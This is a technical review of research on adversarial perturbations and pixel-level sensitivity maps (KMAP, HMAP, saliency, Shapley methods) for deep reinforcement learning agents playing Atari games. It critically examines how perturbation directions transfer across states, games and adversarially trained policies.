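This may be further evidence that perturbations for standard policies consist of fine detail, but it is weaker than it looks because the 2023 experiment transformed the perturbation and the screen together, whereas the 2021 one transformed the perturbation by itself. Suppose the screen has an energy of 100 at a low frequency and 0.1 at a high one, and a perturbation adds 0.1 at each, ignoring its interaction with the screen. The energy rises by 0.1% at the low frequency and doubles at the high one. On a graph, the perturbation would appear to affect only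 the high frequency, even though it added the same amount to both.

In the 2024 paper, Korkmaz instead combined the gradients from many states into a single direction to which the policy was sensitive across those states. She took the Fourier transform of this direction for standard and adversarially trained (SA-DDQN) policies in RoadRunner, BankHeist, Pong and Freeway. The transform's larger values were spread more evenly and smoothly for the adversarially trained policies. The transform also extended mainly along one axis for the standard policy, but more along the other for the adversarially trained policy. $E(f)$ cannot detect this change in orientation because it adds up waves of all orientations.

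A more even spread differs from a shift towards low frequencies, and at first sight it suggests the opposite. The paper's pictures of the directions suggest why the spread became more even. After adversarial training, the sensitive pixels were concentrated in small, separate areas of the screen, and a pattern confined to a few pixels has a broad spectrum, as the single changed pixel does. But this concentration makes it harder to explain why the minimal perturbations of 2021 leaned towards low frequencies.

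The two results can both be correct. A direction that summarises many states keeps what their gradients have in common and loses what varies between them. The 2021 curves average the spectra of separate perturbations, which retains the energy of the varying parts. The 2024 gradients also came from all visited states, not only from those where the search found a perturbation below 1/255. The 2024 experiment therefore does not replicate the 2021 one. It confirms that adversarial training changes the spectrum of a policy's sensitivities, but not that the change is always towards lower frequencies.

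## Measuring a policy's sensitivity pixel by pixel

A Fourier spectrum shows how coarse or fine a perturbation is, but not which parts of the screen a policy depends on. Korkmaz's 2021 paper on the vulnerabilities of neural policies introduces two methods for finding those parts, KMAP and HMAP. Both black out one pixel at a time and record how the network's output changes.

### KMAP and the cost of a changed choice

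Let $Z_{i,j}(s)$ be the observation $s$ with the pixel at position $(i,j)$ set to zero, which is black. KMAP finds the greedy action for this altered observation and then looks up that action's Q-value in the original one:

$$K(i,j)=Q(s,a^*)-Q\big(s,\ \arg\max_a Q(Z_{i,j}(s),a)\big).$$

Suppose the original Q-values are 5.0, 4.8 and 2.0. If changing a pixel switches the choice to the second action, the pixel's score is 5.0 - 4.8 = 0.2. If it switches the choice to the third, the score is 3.0. If it lowers all three values by 2 without switching the choice, the score is 0. Scores are never negative because the greedy action has the highest original value.

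The Q-values for the altered observation determine only which action the agent picks. The Q-values for the original observation determine how much worse that action is, because the agent is still in the original state. Zhang and colleagues made the same correction to an attack on robot policies.

A map has 84 × 84 = 7,056 entries, so each state requires that many extra runs of the network. Korkmaz's algorithm adds each score to a running total, so one map can cover many states. Doubling the number of states roughly doubles the scores, and the paper does not give the number of states.

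Blacking out a pixel can change one input by as much as 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a certificate for a perturbation budget of 1/255 does not cover such a change.

### HMAP and the change in action probabilities

HMAP turns the Q-values into probabilities $\pi(s,a)$ with a softmax and takes the cross-entropy between the probabilities before and after the change. Writing $s'$ for $Z_{i,j}(s)$, one can split it into two parts:

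$$H(i,j)=-\sum_a \pi(s,a)\log\pi(s',a)=\underbrace{-\sum_a \pi(s,a)\log\pi(s,a)}_{\text{same for every pixel}}+\underbrace{\sum_a \pi(s,a)\log\frac{\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s',a)}}_{\text{divergence caused by the pixel}} .$$

The first part is the entropy of the original probabilities, which is constant for a given state. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the only part that depends on the pixel. It is zero if changing the pixel leaves the probabilities unchanged and positive otherwise.

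The table continues the example with invented Q-values for four altered observations. The constant is 0.79.

| Q-values with the pixel blacked out | KMAP | HMAP | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7, 4.9, 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| 4.0, 3.8, 4.1 | 3.0 | 1.16 | 0.37 |
| 3.0, 2.8, 0.0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 5.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 0 | 1.49 | 0.69 |

The pixel in the last row has the highest HMAP score, yet blacking it out only increases the lead of the action the policy had already chosen. Korkmaz prefers KMAP because a change in the probabilities need not change the decision. But KMAP gives a score of 0 to a pixel that cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.01, although almost any further change would then flip the action.

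### The heatmaps for three games

Korkmaz drew both kinds of map in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway for a policy with standard training and for one trained with SA-DDQN.

In RoadRunner, the standard policy's KMAP scores were concentrated in several rows of the screen that the agent cannot visit, while the adversarially trained policy's scores were concentrated in one column elsewhere. In Freeway, the standard policy was sensitive in the area where it plays, while the map for the adversarially trained policy showed a regular grid. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training separates a policy's vulnerabilities from the features that matter for good play. The grid might also come from the network's filters, which in networks of this kind usually move across the screen several pixels at a time.

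In BankHeist, by contrast, Korkmaz found similar patterns in the standard and adversarially trained policies, and concluded that the sensitivity to certain features had survived adversarial training. The standard policy's pattern lies on the fuel gauge, which matters because a player who runs out of fuel loses a life. But the two blocks of 15 pixels that the paper compares have a similar shape and do not overlap, so they are weak evidence that both policies use the same feature.

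Korkmaz concludes from these maps that adversarial training removes a policy's sensitivity to some non-robust features and creates sensitivity to new ones. The maps do differ, and Korkmaz later found different sensitive directions with a gradient-based method too. But the 2021 experiment did not compare two policies trained in the same way. Two standard training runs with different random starting weights might also produce policies sensitive to different pixels, and this could account for some of the difference that Korkmaz attributes to adversarial training.

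### Sparsity and entropy

Korkmaz also reduces each map to two numbers. The first is a measure of sparsity,

$$S(K)=\frac{\|K\|_1}{\|K\|_2},$$

the sum of the scores divided by their Euclidean length. If $n$ pixels have equal scores and the rest have none, it equals $\sqrt n$. It therefore runs from 1 for a single sensitive pixel to $\sqrt{7056}=84$ for a uniform map, and a lower value means a sparser map.

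The second number is the entropy of the map's softmax, which gives each pixel a weight proportional to $e^{K(i,j)}$. The entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread, from 0, when one pixel has all the weight, to $\ln 7056=8.8616$, when all pixels have equal weight. These are the results for KMAP, with Pong as a fourth game.

| Game | Sparsity measure: standard | Adversarial | Entropy: standard | Adversarial |
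|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 20.5 | 8.8287 | 0.0807 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 4.9 | 0.0055 | almost 0 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 11.3 | 1.2346 | 0.6973 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 1.95 | 8.8615 | 8.5658 |

Both numbers are lower after adversarial training in every game. In Pong, the sparsity measure falls from the value that about 2,480 equally sensitive pixels would give to the value that about 4 would give.

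The two measures nevertheless give conflicting results for individual maps. The adversarially trained Pong policy has about four sensitive pixels by the sparsity measure, but an entropy close to that of a uniform map. The standard BankHeist policy has the equivalent of 1,475 sensitive pixels by the sparsity measure, but its entropy implies that one pixel has nearly all the weight.

The disagreement arises because the softmax depends on the scale of the scores. For example, a map might give four pixels the same score and the other 7,052 a score of zero.

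| Score of the four pixels | Sparsity measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8.861 |
| 5 | 2 | 8.554 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.204 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.386 |

The pattern is the same in every row, yet the entropy ranges from almost the maximum to a sixth of the maximum. Larger Q-values or a longer running total would lower the entropy in the same way. Entropy therefore cannot be used to compare spread between different games, or between policies whose Q-values differ in scale.

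The entropy partly reflects the size of the scores, which the sparsity measure ignores. The adversarially trained Pong map closely matches the second row of the table, so a few of its pixels probably have totals of about 5. The standard Pong map is so close to uniform after the softmax that no pixel can have a total much above 1. In Freeway, no pixel can have a total above 5 after standard training, but at least one must have 14 or more after adversarial training.

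If the maps cover equal numbers of states, adversarial training therefore raised the highest scores in these two games. The higher scores are better evidence of new sensitivities than the sparsity measure is, because a map would also become sparser if the policy only lost most of its old sensitivities. The higher scores could still be due to the scale of the Q-values. *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) found that adversarially trained networks give their best actions higher Q-values than standard networks do, although the policies obtain similar rewards.

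The HMAP results are much less informative. All eight sparsity values lie between 83.9 and 84. In the map with the lowest value, for the adversarially trained Freeway policy, the scores typically vary by about 4.5% around their average. In the other seven maps, the scores vary by no more than about 0.2%. The constant in each HMAP score probably hides most of the differences between pixels.

Adding a constant to every score does not change the softmax, so the entropy of an HMAP map depends only on the divergences. The entropy is above 8.86 in six of the eight maps, which means no pixel changed the action probabilities much more than the others did. The exceptions are the adversarially trained policies in Freeway (0.57) and BankHeist (0.54), where one or two pixels have most of the weight.

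### Can the network judge the actions it rejects?

KMAP uses the network's Q-values to evaluate a changed action, so its scores are only as accurate as the network's estimates for actions it does not normally take. Korkmaz (2021) found in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions* that adversarial training makes these estimates less accurate.

The test changes the agent's actions rather than its observations. In a randomly chosen fraction of states, the agent has to take the action with the second-highest Q-value. Korkmaz measured the loss as a normalised impact, with the lowest score available in the game as the minimum. Standard policies lost less than policies trained with SA-DDQN. In BankHeist, the standard policy never lost more than 55%, even when it had to take the second-best action in a large fraction of states.

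A larger loss alone does not prove that a network's estimates are wrong, since the network may have correctly estimated that its second choice is much worse than its first. The 2026 paper also forces the action with the lowest Q-value, which is a stronger test. The table gives the average loss as the fraction of altered decisions rises from 0 to 1.

| Game | Training | Second-best action | Lowest-ranked action |
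|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Standard | 0.191 | 0.398 |
| BankHeist | Adversarial | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | Standard | 0.247 | 0.393 |
| RoadRunner | Adversarial | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | Standard | 0.302 | 0.311 |
| Freeway | Adversarial | 0.351 | 0.241 |

In all three games, the adversarially trained policy lost less by taking the action it ranked last than by taking the one it ranked second. The standard policies lost more by taking the last-ranked action, though in Freeway the difference was within the margin of error. In the *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz also reports larger losses from second-best actions for RADIAL in BankHeist and RoadRunner. This is somewhat surprising because RADIAL's penalty accounts for how much worse each alternative is.

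Korkmaz attributes this to adversarial training prioritizing keeping the top action ranked first over estimating values accurately. In a small example from the 2026 paper, with two states and three actions, a distorted Q-function has a lower training loss than the correct one. With numbers that fit the example's conditions, the true values of the actions in one state might be 1, 0.11 and 0.10. Raising the first to 1.05 also raises the third to 0.105, because the two share parameters, and lowering the second to 0.1045 puts it last. These changes widen the best action's lead, which reduces the penalty by more than the estimation errors add to the loss.

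The example gives the penalty full weight and omits SA-DDQN's margin $c$, beyond which a larger lead no longer reduces the penalty. With a perturbation of length 0.1, the correct Q-function already leads by about 0.75, so if $c$ were smaller than that, the distortion would not reduce the penalty. The proof shows that a penalty of this general kind can reorder actions, but the evidence that SA-DDQN does so comes from the games.

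That evidence is also indirect. A Q-value estimates the reward after one departure from the policy followed by normal play, while the test forces departures repeatedly. A more direct check would force a single action, let the policy continue, and compare the final score with the estimate.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, an adversarially trained network estimates the action values as 5.0, 4.8 and 2.0, but the true values of the second and third actions are swapped. KMAP then gives a score of 3.0 to a pixel that flips the choice to the third action, although the flip reduces the true value by only 0.2. KMAP would still correctly identify the pixels that change the decision, but its scores would be a poor guide to lost reward. This affects the comparison between standard and adversarial training for which Korkmaz used KMAP.

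### Why black is not a neutral value

Setting a pixel to zero has no effect if the pixel is already black. For a linear function with weights $w_i$, zeroing pixel $i$ changes the output by $w_i s_i$, so the result depends on the pixel's brightness as well as on the network's sensitivity. KMAP also only darkens pixels, so it cannot be used to test whether a policy would react to a bright spot added to a dark area, such as the fake ball that Huang and colleagues drew in Pong.

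Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, had avoided constant replacement values for a related reason. A grey square laid over part of a picture removes information, but it also adds a new colour and new edges, to which the network may respond. They blurred a small region instead. In Pong this spreads out the ball's pixels and makes its position less certain. They then measured

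$$S(i,j)=\tfrac12\,\big\|z(I)-z(I')\big\|^2,$$

where $I$ is the original frame, $I'$ is the frame blurred around position $(i,j)$, and $z$ is the vector of the network's action scores before the softmax. Using the scores from before the softmax gave sharper maps than using probabilities, which may be another reason why HMAP shows so little.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, discusses the same problem in tests of such maps. If one tests a map by deleting the features it marks as important, the result depends on what replaces them, and fixed values can distort it. Blackening a single pixel on an Atari screen changes the image much less than deleting a region, but KMAP's results might still change with another replacement value. One could test this by recomputing the maps with white pixels, or with the average of the neighbouring pixels.

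### Saliency maps and their critics

KMAP produces saliency maps, pictures that mark the parts of an input that most influence a network's output. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides saliency methods for policies into three groups, based on whether they use perturbations, gradients, or an attention mechanism inside the network.

Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to explain the behaviour of A3C agents. Their Pong agent regularly won points with a shot that the computer opponent could not return. While the agent prepared this shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that exploits a predictable opponent.

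To test the maps, they also trained agents to imitate an expert player and added pixels at the top of the screen that showed the expert's next move. For a control group, these pixels were random. Both groups played equally well, but in all three games the maps showed clearly which agents relied on the hints. Of 31 students who watched videos of one agent from each group, 48% at first thought the agent with the hints had the more robust strategy. After seeing the maps, 26% did.

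In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Their alternative is to turn each explanation into a prediction and test it by changing the game. In Breakout, players gain by breaking a tunnel through a wall of bricks, and saliency maps often highlight the tunnel. If the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the highlight should follow when the experimenter moves the tunnel sideways. It did not follow reliably, weakening when the bricks moved left and growing stronger when they moved right. The agent may have learned something about one part of the wall rather than the more general skill that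 the map alone had suggested.

A result from Amidar, a maze game, bears more directly on KMAP. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, leaving the rest of the game unchanged. The agent earned less reward under every alteration, mostly because it died early, yet the score's saliency followed nearly the same course as before. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27. In a third experiment, they moved enemies closer to the player and found almost no change in the enemies' saliency, although closer enemies had looked more salient to the eye.

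Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool that can suggest hypotheses about a policy but does not establish explanations. They tested one training algorithm on two games, which is little evidence for such a general conclusion. Still, whoever offers an explanation has to justify it, and one clear failure is enough to show that the maps need checking.

The same caution applies to RoadRunner, where the standard policy was sensitive to rows that the agent cannot visit. Those rows may still display something useful, as the score did in Amidar, so the dependence is not necessarily irrational. To test it, one would alter those rows throughout an episode, alter the same number of pixels elsewhere for comparison, and see which change reduces reward more. Korkmaz did not run such a test in 2021, so the heatmaps show where single decisions are sensitive but not how much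 reward depends on those locations.

### Pixels that matter only together

Suppose a policy moves its paddle up if at least one of two ball pixels is bright. When both are bright, blacking out either one alone changes nothing, so KMAP gives both a score of 0 although the decision depends entirely on them. This could easily happen in Atari games, where most objects cover several pixels. Testing every pair of pixels would take about 25 million runs of the network for each state, and testing larger groups would take far too many.

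Much recent work on attribution for policies starts from this problem. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a paper on robot policies that take both images and language, notes that changing one input at a time does not reveal which inputs duplicate or complement each other. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that feature to those already present, taken over every possible order of adding the features. In the two-pixel example, whichever pixel comes first causes the move and the second adds nothing, so each receives half the credit.

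*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a framework called SVERL that can divide three quantities among the input features: the policy's choice of action, the reward it obtains, and the reward it predicts. KMAP mixes the first and the third, because it detects a change in the chosen action and uses predicted reward to measure the effect of that change. Measuring the two separately would help with adversarially trained networks, whose predictions are unreliable for the actions they reject.

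Shapley values also require a rule for handling absent features, because a trained policy has no defined output for an observation with missing features. *ReShap* (2026) warns that crude masking can create states unlike any in training and make the attributions unreliable. For predicted reward, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) averages the network's predictions over the states that share the remaining features, rather than substituting a fixed value for the absent ones. It proves that no other function of the remaining features approximates the full prediction with lower mean squared error.

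The same paper proves that a feature's contribution to the probability of an action averages to zero over the states a policy visits. Contributions are measured relative to the policy's average behaviour, so a feature that makes an action more likely in some states must make it less likely in others. Added up over a long run of play, these contributions would therefore nearly cancel out. KMAP's scores are never negative, so they do not cancel, but this also means that their totals cannot show in which direction a pixel shifts the policy.

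The main obstacle is the number of pixel subsets, about $10^{2124}$ for a screen of 7,056 pixels, so any practical method has to approximate or group the inputs. *ReShap* first compresses each image into a short list of features. *IMPACT-VLA* treats each type of input during each phase of a task as one player, and reruns the robot policy in its environment for every combination it tests. The reruns capture an input's effect on later observations, which a map of single decisions misses, but the method lacks the fine spatial detail that KMAP provides.

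### Checking a map against a known answer

Quantitative studies of saliency in reinforcement learning are still rare. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts only two earlier systematic studies. One found that the saliency maps of Atari agents grew more like the gaze patterns of human players during training, and that this was associated with better play. In the ARB4WM benchmark, Zhang and colleagues covered parts of the image to map the sensitivity of four Dreamer-type agents with and without attacks, and used entropy to measure how widely that sensitivity was spread. Their example maps all come from a single frame of one task, so they illustrate the method more than they support any general pattern.

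Agreement with human gaze does not prove a map correct either, since a network may use different information than people do. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that even the hint-pixel experiment confirmed only a feature that the experimenters had added themselves. They rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program and matched the original emulator's memory and screen exactly in all 64 games they tested. Every step from joystick to screen is known, so researchers can check whether an attribution method finds the true cause of a pixel. The test covers only the console and not the neural network that plays on it, so a method that passes could still fail on a trained policy.

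Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose to judge explanation methods by how useful they are for repairing a faulty agent. They would damage an agent on purpose, for instance by making a temperature sensor read 5 °C too high, and ask an AI coding agent to repair it using one explanation method. The method's score would be the repaired agent's performance, compared with repairs made without any explanation method. The proposal has no results yet.

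## Sensitive directions shared between states, games and training methods

KMAP alters one pixel in one state at a time. Korkmaz's paper on features shared between games instead takes a whole perturbation computed in one state and adds it to observations from other states and other games, and to the input of other policies. Research on image classifiers is the source of the idea that if the same change also misleads a network the attacker never used, the cause may lie in the games rather than in one network's weights.

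### The non-robust features hypothesis

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that small perturbations mislead classifiers because classifiers rely on real but fragile patterns in the data. For two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

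$$\mathbb E\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]>0 .$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an adversary has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]>0 .$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on unmodified inputs but not after an adversary perturbs them. Suppose that a patch of background is 0.002 brighter than average in every image of one class and 0.002 darker in every image of the other. The patch predicts the label perfectly, so its usefulness is 1. An adversary who can change each pixel by 1/255, or 0.0039, can reverse the difference and lower the patch's usefulness to -0.96. A person would notice neither the pattern nor the change, but standard training does not penalize a model for using a pattern that improves accuracy.

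To test the hypothesis, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed the CIFAR-10 training images until a standard classifier assigned each one to a randomly chosen class. They relabelled each image with that class, so most labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. The perturbations were almost the only link between the images and their labels, so they must contain patterns that help to classify real images. In a harder version, all images in a given class received the same wrong label, which made the visible features misleading, but the new network still reached 43.7% accuracy.

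The hypothesis also explains why perturbations transfer between networks, since networks trained on the same data would learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those that learned most from the relabelled images were also misled most often by the original network's perturbations.

They did not rule out other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that use features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

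For policies, the hypothesis implies that a game's screens contain faint patterns that help a network choose actions. Policies trained separately on the same game should then be sensitive to the same patterns, and a change that disturbs a pattern in one state should often disturb it in other states.

### What counts as a high-sensitivity direction

Let $G(u)$ be the expected total reward when the policy receives $s_t+u$ instead of $s_t$ at every step of an episode. Korkmaz calls a vector $v$ a high-sensitivity direction if, for some $\epsilon>0$,

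$$G(\epsilon v)\ll G(0)\qquad\text{but}\qquad G(\epsilon r)\approx G(0),$$

where $r$ is a random vector of the same length as $v$. To draw $r$, one takes independent Gaussian noise for each input and rescales the whole vector. The definition compares rewards because a changed action may be harmless. It sets no numerical threshold for a large loss and no upper limit on $\epsilon$.

Korkmaz proves that such directions exist for a simple linear policy, which gives each action $a$ the score $\langle w_a,s\rangle$ (the sum of the inputs multiplied by that action's weights) and takes the action with the highest score. The proof assumes that the weight vectors have similar lengths and overlap only partly, so that

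$$\langle w_a,w_{a'}\rangle<\alpha\,\min\big(\|w_a\|^2,\|w_{a'}\|^2\big)\quad\text{with }\alpha<1 .$$

It also assumes that, in a set of states that supplies much of the reward, the best action leads every other action by more than $c$ and less than $d$. Finally, it assumes that one action $b$ earns no reward in many of these states. Under these conditions, $w_b$ is a high-sensitivity direction.

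Adding $\epsilon w_b$ to the observation raises the score of $b$ by $\epsilon\|w_b\|^2$ and every other score by less than $\alpha\epsilon\|w_b\|^2$. Action $b$ was less than $d$ behind. With

$$\epsilon=\frac{2d}{(1-\alpha)\|w_b\|^2}$$

it gains more than $2d$ on every rival and wins by more than $d$, so the policy takes the harmful action in all of these states.

A random vector barely changes any action's score, because in a high-dimensional space it is nearly perpendicular to every weight vector. Suppose the weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the best action leads by between 1 and 2. Then $\epsilon$ is 4. Adding $4w_b$ raises the score of $b$ by 4 and leaves the others unchanged. A random vector of length 4, spread over the 28,224 inputs of an Atari observation, typically changes each score by 4/168, or 0.024, far too little to overturn a lead of 1.

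The proposition explains the contrast with noise, but it does not show that the harmful change is small. In this example, a change of length 4 spread evenly over the observation would shift each input by about six grey levels. The direction works in every state because a linear policy has the same weights everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes from state to state, so only experiments can show whether one direction works throughout an episode.

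### One direction for a whole episode

Korkmaz computed perturbations with the Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net methods and rescaled them all to the same $\ell_2$ length, chosen so that Gaussian noise of that length would do little harm. As a baseline, she computed a new direction in every state. She then computed a single direction in a random state of one episode and added it to every observation of another episode. For the test between games, she computed the direction in a random state of a different game, using a policy trained on that game.

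The table gives the normalised impact on standard policies, averaged over ten episodes. Each pair lists the elastic-net result first and the Carlini–Wagner result second.

| Game | New direction in every state | One direction, same game | One direction, other game | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.646 / 0.694 | 0.764 / 0.118 | 0.496 / 0.022 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.821 / 0.876 | 0.961 / 0.649 | 0.816 / 0.919 | 0.027 |
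| JamesBond | 0.098 / 0.038 | 0.612 / 0.019 | 0.910 / 0.304 | 0.038 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.750 / 0.646 | 0.980 / 0.956 | 0.993 / 0.036 | 0.054 |
| TimePilot | 0.815 / 0.334 | 0.517 / 0.228 | 0.312 / 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Pong | 0.995 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.946 / 0.966 | 0.045 |

With the elastic-net method, one fixed direction did far more harm than noise in every game, even when it came from another game. Carlini–Wagner directions from other games were no worse than noise in BankHeist, TimePilot and CrazyClimber. In CrazyClimber, a direction from another game had an impact of 0.993 with elastic-net but 0.036 with Carlini–Wagner, which is below the figure for noise. RoadRunner and Pong were the only games where directions from another game destroyed most of the score with both methods.

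### The push towards one action

In JamesBond, one fixed elastic-net direction did far more harm than directions tailored to each state (0.612 against 0.098) because it kept pushing the policy towards a single action, action 12, much as $w_b$ does in the linear example. Errors that vary from state to state can partly cancel, as when a step left follows a step right. In CrazyClimber, the constant push left the agent stuck where almost any other action would have freed it.

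A fixed direction does not always do more harm than tailored ones. With the elastic-net attack, the fixed direction did less harm in TimePilot, and with Carlini–Wagner, the fixed direction did more harm only in CrazyClimber.

To measure how the perturbation changed the policy's decisions, Korkmaz recorded at each step which action the policy would have taken without it. The table shows the share of changed decisions that went to one action, or to one type of action in RoadRunner.

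| Game | Action | Share of changed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| CrazyClimber | 1 | 70.8% |
| BankHeist | 16 | 38.0% |
| JamesBond | 12 | 34.5% |
| RoadRunner | 4 and 12 (left, with or without firing) | 27.9% |
| TimePilot | 1 | 18.5% |

RoadRunner has 18 actions, so an even split would give any two of them about 11% together. But some action always has the largest share, so TimePilot's 18.5% is weak evidence of a systematic push.

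Korkmaz argues that a consistent shift towards one action suggests a non-robust feature that the policy uses to choose that action. She adds that the lack of such a shift would not be evidence against a feature, because the same pattern may call for different actions in different states.

A network can be sensitive to a pattern that was never useful. In a linear policy trained by gradient descent, the weight on a pixel that is always black keeps its random starting value, because each update is proportional to the pixel's brightness. Brightening many such pixels can then push the policy towards one action in every state, although they carried no information about the game. A shift towards one action is therefore evidence that states share a sensitive direction, but not that the direction is a useful feature.

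### From standard policies to SA-DDQN

Korkmaz also computed directions on standard policies and added them to the observations of policies trained with SA-DDQN. In the cross-game tests on RoadRunner and Pong, the directions came from CrazyClimber.

| Game of the SA-DDQN policy | Noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
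| Pong | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

These losses are a serious weakness because the attacker needs no access to the defended policy. The figures do not fully support Korkmaz's conclusion that the two kinds of policy "share the exact same high-sensitivity directions". In RoadRunner, the impact of 0.397 on the defended policy is well below the impact of either method's fixed direction on the standard policy (0.961 and 0.649). Adversarial training seems to have reduced the sensitivity there without removing it.

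The total loss in Pong does not necessarily contradict SA-DDQN's certificates, which cover only changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. Korkmaz instead limited the $\ell_2$ length of the change, and a length of 0.66, for example, allows a change of about 17 grey levels in each of 100 input pixels.

### How strict is the comparison with noise?

The definition uses a single random direction, but the paper does not specify whether the experiments kept one random vector for a whole episode or drew new noise for every frame. New noise changes direction each frame, so if much of the harm comes from perturbing every frame in the same direction, the control should also keep its direction fixed. The strictest control would use many fixed random vectors, since a single one might happen to be harmless.

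The control also differs in shape from the sparse elastic-net perturbations, because Gaussian noise spreads its length over all pixels. Some of the damage might come from a few bright or dark dots that resemble game objects, whatever their exact position. This could also explain why elastic-net directions transferred between games more reliably than Carlini–Wagner ones. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found in 2017 that perturbations generally did less harm when they came from a policy trained with a different algorithm, but those with an $\ell_1$ limit, which change a few pixels by a large amount, lost little of their effect in most cases.

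One could test whether the direction of an elastic-net perturbation matters by randomly shuffling its pixels and adding the result to every frame. Shuffling keeps the size of every change but destroys the spatial pattern. If the shuffled version did as much harm, the original direction would not be unusually harmful.

Choosing a length at which noise does little harm was still sensible. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that even small uniform noise substantially reduced the scores of ordinary Atari agents, perhaps because game screens lack the natural variation found in photographs. They therefore attacked only agents trained with noise, so that noise alone could not explain the losses.

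### Fixed perturbations in other experiments

Other researchers have confirmed that one perturbation can work across the states of a game. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) recorded one episode of a policy's play and kept the states where the choice of action seemed to matter most. Their algorithm tests the perturbation on each of these states in turn. If the perturbation fails to change the action, the algorithm adds the smallest change that does, then cuts the total back to the size limit. The attacker can then add the finished perturbation to later observations without further computation.

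Tekgul and colleagues tested three kinds of agent on Breakout, Freeway and Pong. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, some attacks removed all reward. A fixed perturbation could also destroy the performance of robustly trained Pong agents, at larger budgets of 0.05 or more. This is better evidence for shared directions within a game than Korkmaz's results alone. However, Tekgul and colleagues searched for a perturbation that works in many states, whereas Korkmaz found that a perturbation computed in only one state often works in others.

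In the CopyCAT attack, as described in the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), the attacker prepares one perturbation for each action, optimising it over recorded observations to make that action as likely as possible. During play, the attacker can steer the policy towards a chosen action by adding the matching perturbation to any observation.

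### Features of the games or of the networks?

Korkmaz interprets the transfer between games as a sign that the training environments share non-robust features. The transfer could also come from similarities between the agents, which are all convolutional Q-networks (networks that slide small filters across the image) and receive preprocessed screens of the same size. Korkmaz compared four variants of double DQN in Pong and found an impact of 1.0 for a fixed direction in all of them. But these variants differ only in how the network computes its final values and which past experiences it trains on, and Pong is the game where nearly every attack succeeded.

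Convolution alone can create shared directions. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) proved that the most sensitive direction of a simplified linear convolutional network is a single Fourier wave, whatever its filters have learned. Their experiments on real networks largely supported this result. On CIFAR-10, one wave with an amplitude limit of 10/255 changed between 51% and 82% of the predictions of four convolutional networks, while random noise with the same limit changed 5 to 8%. Networks without convolution mostly lacked this sensitivity. A direction could therefore transfer from CrazyClimber to RoadRunner because both networks are convolutional, even if the two games share no useful pattern.

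Korkmaz, in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the damage from transferred directions is uncorrelated with how similar two games look. One would expect this if the shared network design caused the damage. But the result does not settle the matter, because the similarity measure imitates human perception and could miss faint patterns that the games share.

Comparisons within one game give better evidence that the task matters. Inkawhich and colleagues trained substitute networks to predict an agent's actions, its future reward or the next frame, and perturbations computed with these networks also misled the agents. The networks that imitated the agent's actions gave the strongest attacks, about as damaging as those from a second agent trained on the same game, and the frame predictors generally gave the weakest. Convolution alone cannot easily explain this ranking, since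 all the substitutes processed the same screens. A network that learns a task closer to the agent's probably becomes sensitive to more of the same patterns.

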